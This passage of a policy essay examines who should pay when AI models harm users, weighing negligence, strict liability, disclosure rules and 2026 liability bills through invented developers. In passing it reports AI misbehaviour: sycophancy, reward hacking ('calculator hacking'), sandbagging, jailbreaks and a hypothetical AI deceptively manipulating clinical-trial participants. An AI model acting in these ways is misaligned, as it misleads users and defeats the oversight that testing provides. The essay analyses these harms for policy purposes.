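The existing rules mostly avoid this problem because they refer to the state of the art or to the developer's own framework instead of naming tests, but this also means they give little guidance. A developer in California can write a modest framework, follow it and satisfy that part of the law with weak tests.

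Both state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, also add to the duties under other laws and leave existing rights and remedies intact, so a developer can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it published the required documents. Those documents, and a clean report from an outside auditor, may still impress jurors.

The documents can help the injured person too. Neither law lets the man who stopped taking his medication sue over a breach of its testing and disclosure rules, but his lawyers can read what the developer published. If the system card describes weeks of testing for biological weapons and none for health advice, they have good reason to ask for the internal records.

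Regulators could require evidence that a developer's tests work, which would make the rules more specific without dictating which tests to use. For example, an outside body could plant a flaw in a copy of the model, make it appear in one reply in 1,000, and measure how often the developer's tests catch it. The developer could replace its tests whenever better ones appeared, and a saturated test would fail the check. The outside body would have to keep changing the planted flaws, or developers would soon build tests that caught little besides those flaws.

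## Responsibility for flaws that were missed or could not be found

A developer whose tests catch most planted flaws will still release some real ones. When one of them hurts a user, the developer can defend itself with a short argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they were able to know of the danger.
2. No reasonable test would have shown this flaw before release.
3. So the developer is not to blame.

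Calder, the imaginary company whose psychiatrists searched for a month and found nothing, could make this argument sincerely. Ashdown, which never tested its model's health advice, might also make it. Even if the argument succeeds, someone still has to pay the hospital bills of the man who stopped taking his medication.

### Culpable ignorance

The philosopher Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but would have known after reading a recent medical journal. By the time of the treatment, it was too late to find out. What a person was "able to know" therefore has to include what they could have learned by acting differently earlier.

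Ashdown resembles the doctor only if a test would have exposed its flaw. If no test would have exposed it, Ashdown is still to blame for not looking.

Smith also asks whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal. Two doctors may skip the same journal, and only one may ever treat such a baby. If luck shouldn't affect blame, they are equally at fault. By the same reasoning, Ashdown deserves criticism for releasing an untested model whether or not anyone comes to harm. A regulator can act on the untested release alone, while a court hearing an injury claim usually needs someone to have been harmed.

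Gideon Rosen sets a much more demanding condition for blame in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003). On his view, failing to look is blameworthy only if the person knew they ought to look, or was to blame for not knowing that. Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Rosen later concluded that we can rarely be confident such a moment occurred, so we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. A manager at Ashdown who sincerely believed that health advice needed no testing would escape blame, even if the belief was foolish.

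William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or overconfidence, if they could reasonably be expected to do better. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), holds people responsible for missing what they should have realized from their evidence, if the failure comes from their own character and habits of mind.

The critics have the better case about companies. Under Rosen's rule, the developers most confident in their own models would have the best excuse. A company can also correct for overconfidence in ways a single person can't, for example by paying outsiders to disagree with it.

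Unlike the doctor, a company may have one employee who knows what another needs to know. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff saw warning signs, but the leaders of the response missed their significance. A company that lets warnings get lost between teams is partly responsible for what its leaders don't know.

### Paying without being to blame

Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should apply strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes a similar case, comparing AI with blasting and nuclear waste, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

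Weil thinks negligence law covers too little of what a developer does. If the driver of an SUV hits someone, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability when someone jailbreaks its model, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count that risk as a cost, along with the risk from flaws it can't find. If it couldn't reduce the risk yet, it could delay the release until it could.

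Calder could then pay the man's costs without anyone calling it careless. But its lack of fault doesn't explain why it should pay instead of the man's insurer or the taxpayer. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would look at what kind of risk remains and who can reduce or insure it. Financial advice from an AI fails this test because markets fall for everyone at once, and the company behind the adviser can neither prevent that nor insure against it.

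Bad medical advice comes closer to passing the test. Only the developer can change the model, and an insurer can cover occasional injuries. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so one flaw could injure thousands of people in the same month and lead to thousands of claims at once. An insurer would want to know how likely that was before setting a price.

Strict liability for every AI harm would go too far. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes it, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different harms. Weil's tiger comparison also supports a limit. A tiger's owner pays for harm that comes from what makes tigers dangerous, even if they were careful, but a visitor who trips over the cage has to prove the owner was careless. A chatbot giving someone the wrong train time is more like the visitor tripping, so that person should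 also have to prove carelessness.

### Releasing a model with known kinds of flaw

A developer can be right that no test would have revealed a particular flaw and still have known enough to hesitate before release. Every large developer releases models knowing that they flatter users, invent facts and can be jailbroken, and that its tests miss some cases. Similarly, a water company that expects one pipe in a thousand to burst each year can't claim that a burst took it by surprise just because it didn't know which pipe would fail.

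A water company isn't careless just because it runs a network of pipes and knows some will burst. Developers who know that some harm will happen have a weaker claim to ignorance, but they are to blame only if accepting the risk was unreasonable. A developer with a good estimate of the harm, sensible safeguards and a useful product may not be to blame at all. For a new kind of flaw, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the developer may have known only that new models bring surprises, which is true of most new technology.

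Abungu argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability itself, which would make them responsible for these surprises too. Engineers always decide what to leave out of a problem. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers set a goal and leave the method to training. They use transformers, the network design behind today's language models, because these perform better than more transparent designs such as decision trees. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and concludes that developers who benefit from them should not be able to use the resulting opacity as an excuse.

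Abungu considers three objections. The first is that such complex systems are inherently unpredictable. Abungu answers that different choices would make them less so, and that ignoring a known risk is itself a choice. The second is that companies spend heavily on interpretability. Abungu regards this work as a late repair to models built mainly for performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu replies, as the court did in the case of the tugs without radios, that a common practice can still be careless.

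The first answer is the weakest. A decision tree cannot hold a conversation about lithium, so a developer that gave up transformers would have no chatbot to release. The argument is stronger for narrower decisions where the developer had a usable alternative. For example, OpenAI chose to reward GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings and could have left that signal out.

#### Abungu's proposal

Before a negligence case reaches a jury, a judge has to decide whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. In some American states, the judge can dismiss the case at this stage because the harm was not foreseeable. Abungu's proposal has three parts:

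1. Courts should leave the law alone where it already treats injured people fairly. In Oregon, for example, they effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable when deciding on duty.
2. Other courts should stop demanding detailed proof so early. Courts in states such as New York examine the particular facts, and Abungu would have them treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, which Abungu would reserve for extraordinary cases, such as threats to national security.
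3. Juries should still examine the facts when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue at the outset that nobody could have foreseen this exact scheduling error, and the judge might end the case on that ground. Under the proposal, the case would go to a jury.

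The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu grants that this objection has some force, but points out that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, and that the rule might encourage more transparent designs. Abungu also responds to fears that the rule would unsettle negligence law or discourage innovation, arguing that it covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, and that careful developers could still win.

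The narrow scope makes the proposal easier to accept but also less useful. A chatbot that only gives advice may not count as an autonomous agent, so the man with the medication might gain nothing from it. Calder could still persuade the jury that it had searched carefully.

### Negligence, innovation and cost

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and disputes Weil's account of its limits. A court can find that releasing a product was careless even if the maker took every available precaution. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself against a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Such a defence could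 hurt the developer, because a developer that knowingly releases a model it can't control risks punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish.

If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence and strict liability differ less than Weil suggests for models that are plainly too dangerous to release. They still differ for a useful model with a few hidden flaws. Calder would probably win under negligence but could lose under a broad strict liability rule.

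Weil doesn't expect strict liability to hold back useful AI, because if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the harm. But this works only for benefits that customers pay for. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring $300 million in benefits to people who pay nothing for them, and cause $200 million in harm that nobody can prevent. Society would gain $200 million from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $100 million by releasing the model, so it would keep it back.

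Concern for such benefits is the best reason to be cautious about wider liability, though nobody has good figures for their size. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* is wary of expansive liability but grants that its advocates have a point when they say it could start a "race to the top" in safety.

#### Harms too large to pay for

Liability of any kind loses force when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety measures. In the table, the last two columns add the cost of the measures to the expected loss from a catastrophe:

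| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, the basic measures are the cheapest for it and the worst for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, since taking more care could free it from liability. Whether that works depends on which measures courts require. If courts excuse a developer that takes advanced measures, it will choose them, because they would cost it $50 million instead of $60 million. If courts excuse only comprehensive measures, it will still save money by taking the basic ones. Ramakrishnan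 accepts that liability alone can't control risks this large, and wants government or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system running a clinical trial manipulated people into taking part and some of them suffered serious side effects, a court would make the company pay for their injuries and add a sum for the much larger catastrophe that a deceptive system might have caused. Such awards can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten.

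Courts would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, and Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for this. The break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for a near miss, but experts could disagree by a factor of thousands about how much worse it might have been.

### The duty to look

Whichever rule courts apply, the developer is usually the only one able to search properly for flaws. It has the weights, which testers need for weighted sampling or for training a model out of sandbagging, as well as recent conversations to replay and the full records of its models' reasoning. Most outsiders have only black-box access and some old public chats, and a user sees only their own conversations. Ramakrishnan adds that many independent experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access.

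A company has a much stronger duty than anyone else to search for a danger if it creates the danger, profits from it and is the only one able to find it. It must search in proportion to the possible harm and act on the results, but it doesn't have to find every flaw. By this standard, Ashdown deserves more criticism than Calder for releasing the same flaw.

#### When test records become evidence

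The law can make the duty to look for flaws expensive to fulfil, because an injured person's lawyers can use a developer's test records against it. Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. The injured person would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence that the company knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the model can cause this kind of harm would help the injured person's case even more. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to look for dangers, but regulators can order them to test or investigate.

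The objection applies mainly to ambiguous findings. Records do the most damage to a developer that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway, which the law has good reason to discourage. A developer that finds a flaw and fixes it has a record worth showing to a jury. But a tester's remark that a model "felt" slightly off is easy to set aside before a launch and can look damning in court, so a company's lawyers may advise staff to write less down.

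Lawmakers could respond with a safe harbour, which protects a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) says these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill that would similarly protect developers in exchange for disclosure.

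These shields reward developers for publishing, whether or not they searched well. Under the Illinois bill, a developer could publish a thin protocol, test carelessly and still be safe from a lawsuit unless its conduct was reckless. A narrower shield would do more good. For example, a law could prevent lawyers from using a test result to seek punitive damages if the developer had promptly fixed the flaw the test revealed or warned users about it.

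Required disclosure makes it harder for developers to benefit from staying silent. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose detailed safety documentation for AI, modelled on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care. Without it, they argue, outsiders can't check a developer's safety claims or work out who is liable after an accident. But a duty to disclose test results doesn't help much if developers can avoid running the tests, so the law also has to require testing or penalise developers who don't do it.

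The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would require developers to keep records of their evaluations, red-teaming and incidents for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could apply an adverse presumption, meaning it could assume that the records would have counted against the developer. Ashdown would then no longer benefit from having no records.

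Ramakrishnan suggests a related rule for plain malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's delusions. A jury could find against the developer for carelessness on the evidence of the behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Calder could prove this with its records from the month of testing, but Ashdown would have nothing to show. This is the most promising of the remedies because it makes honest test records valuable to the company that keeps them.

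Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it had not tried to discover and disclose such incidents or had not hired independent evaluators. These measures would make ignorance more expensive, but Ramakrishnan, who lists them, doubts that they would fully cancel the incentive to avoid looking for problems.

### What developers owe when no test would find the flaw

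If testing before release can't reveal a flaw, the developer can still use a staged release, giving the model to a few users first, to limit how many people the flaw harms and how long it lasts. Suppose a model would answer 2 billion messages a day at full release and gives a dangerous reply to one in 10 million. If the developer starts with 1% of messages, the model would produce 30 million replies in a day and a half, enough for a 95% chance of at least one dangerous reply. About three people would receive one in that time, instead of about 300 with a full release.

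Those three people are taking part in a test, probably without knowing it, and everyone else benefits from what happens to them. That is a strong reason to compensate them even if the developer did everything right.

A staged release works only if someone monitors it. A grader that wrongly flags one in every 100,000 sound replies would raise about 300 false alarms during that day and a half, few enough for staff to read. The grader could still miss a kind of flaw it wasn't built to detect, so the developer also needs an easy way for users to report problems and staff with time to investigate them.

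Once the developer knows of a flaw, it can no longer claim that nobody could have found it, and it owes users a warning and a quick fix. A specific warning is far more useful than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. For example, the developer might tell users that the model sometimes approves of plans to stop medication, and that they should ask a doctor first. To withdraw a model quickly, the developer needs to keep an older model ready to run and know the older model's faults. The model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its GPT-4o update was also too sycophantic.

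Insurance can pay for harm that testing fails to prevent. It also gives developers a reason to test, because insurers can charge more to a developer with poor evidence of safety. Weil wants regulators to set insurance requirements based on the most harm a model is likely to cause, which would need better evaluations than exist today. American law caps what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident and makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Weil rejects a cap for AI because such a system would compensate victims without giving developers enough reason to prevent the worst accidents.

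Delaying release is the only adequate response to some dangers. A staged release limits harm that comes in many small cases, but if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one attacker among the first 1% of users could do damage that no warning or refund would repair. A developer that has good reason to suspect such a capability and can't test for it should wait until it can, or until its safeguards would be adequate even if the model had the capability.

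### What is left for open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring and rollback, because it no longer controls the copies. It can still warn people, buy insurance and delay the release. It can also offer the model only through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights if no serious flaw has appeared. This staged release would probably catch common flaws, but reveal less about what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards.

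Ramakrishnan points out that liability can encourage open release. If an attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, the server logs may record the attack. If the attacker uses a private copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Under negligence, a developer has to weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the open release itself careless. Strict liability removes that risk, because the developer's liability wouldn't depend on whether the release was careless.

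Lawsuits also can't address some of the harm. Weil suggests that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 may have helped competitors catch up and pushed the leading companies to hurry. If one of those companies then released a product carelessly, the people it harmed could hardly sue Meta.

A developer can do little about a flaw after it publishes a model's weights, so it should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing them than before offering the same model on its own servers. A flaw that would justify a staged release on those servers may justify keeping the weights private.

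### The proposals of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act, 2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers liable for the largest harms even if they could not have discovered the flaw. Strict liability would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. Ramakrishnan notes that California already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, although an injured person there must still establish liability in the usual way.

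The ARCH Act's thresholds also cover harm that builds up over 12 months, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year could qualify. California's SB 53 counts only single incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends strict liability on the ground that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies hold the evidence. That is a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but it doesn't by itself justify holding a company liable when it can prove it was careful. The stronger justification for strict liability is that the developer chose to impose the risk on people who had no say in it.

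The act would make developers of open-weight models liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release. This could discourage open releases, and developers might struggle to insure against what strangers do with their models for that long. But the time limit at least gives insurers a fixed period to price.

The institute's product liability bill is less strict and covers more ordinary harm. It would treat frontier models as products and have courts consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Following the state of the art would help a developer but would not be a complete defence. A developer of open weights could avoid responsibility if someone else had substantially altered the model, unless it should have known that the release would make those changes possible. Because people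 routinely remove refusals from open models, a developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable.

Congress is considering both regulation and liability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a set of federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would matter most in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had never agreed to use the model, and would do less for a user who follows bad advice.

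Two competing bills also rely on a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. An approval system requires someone other than the developer to review the evidence before release, which no rule about damages can guarantee. It would still depend on tests that miss flaws, and a developer might later cite the approval as proof that it had been careful.

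Other drafts stay closer to existing law. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, that bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let injured people and attorneys general sue.

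The proposals that deal directly with liability would treat a developer's claim that nobody could have found the flaw very differently:

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Would the excuse work? |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Its model causes catastrophic harm | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Its model is defective, judged partly by how well it tested | Sometimes, but following the state of the art is not enough |
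| Blackburn draft | It fails in its duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Probably, if the harm was unforeseeable |
| Illinois bill, as introduced | Existing law applies if it was reckless or did not publish the required documents | It would seldom need the excuse for the largest harms |

The product liability bill would make the most difference for the man who stopped taking his medication. His injury is too small for the ARCH Act unless the same developer's models injured hundreds of others that year. Under the product liability bill, he could use Ashdown's missing records against the company and argue that Birch's fifty blunt questions were too weak a test. He would still have to persuade a court that Calder's model was defective, even though Calder's psychiatrists had spent a month looking for the flaw.
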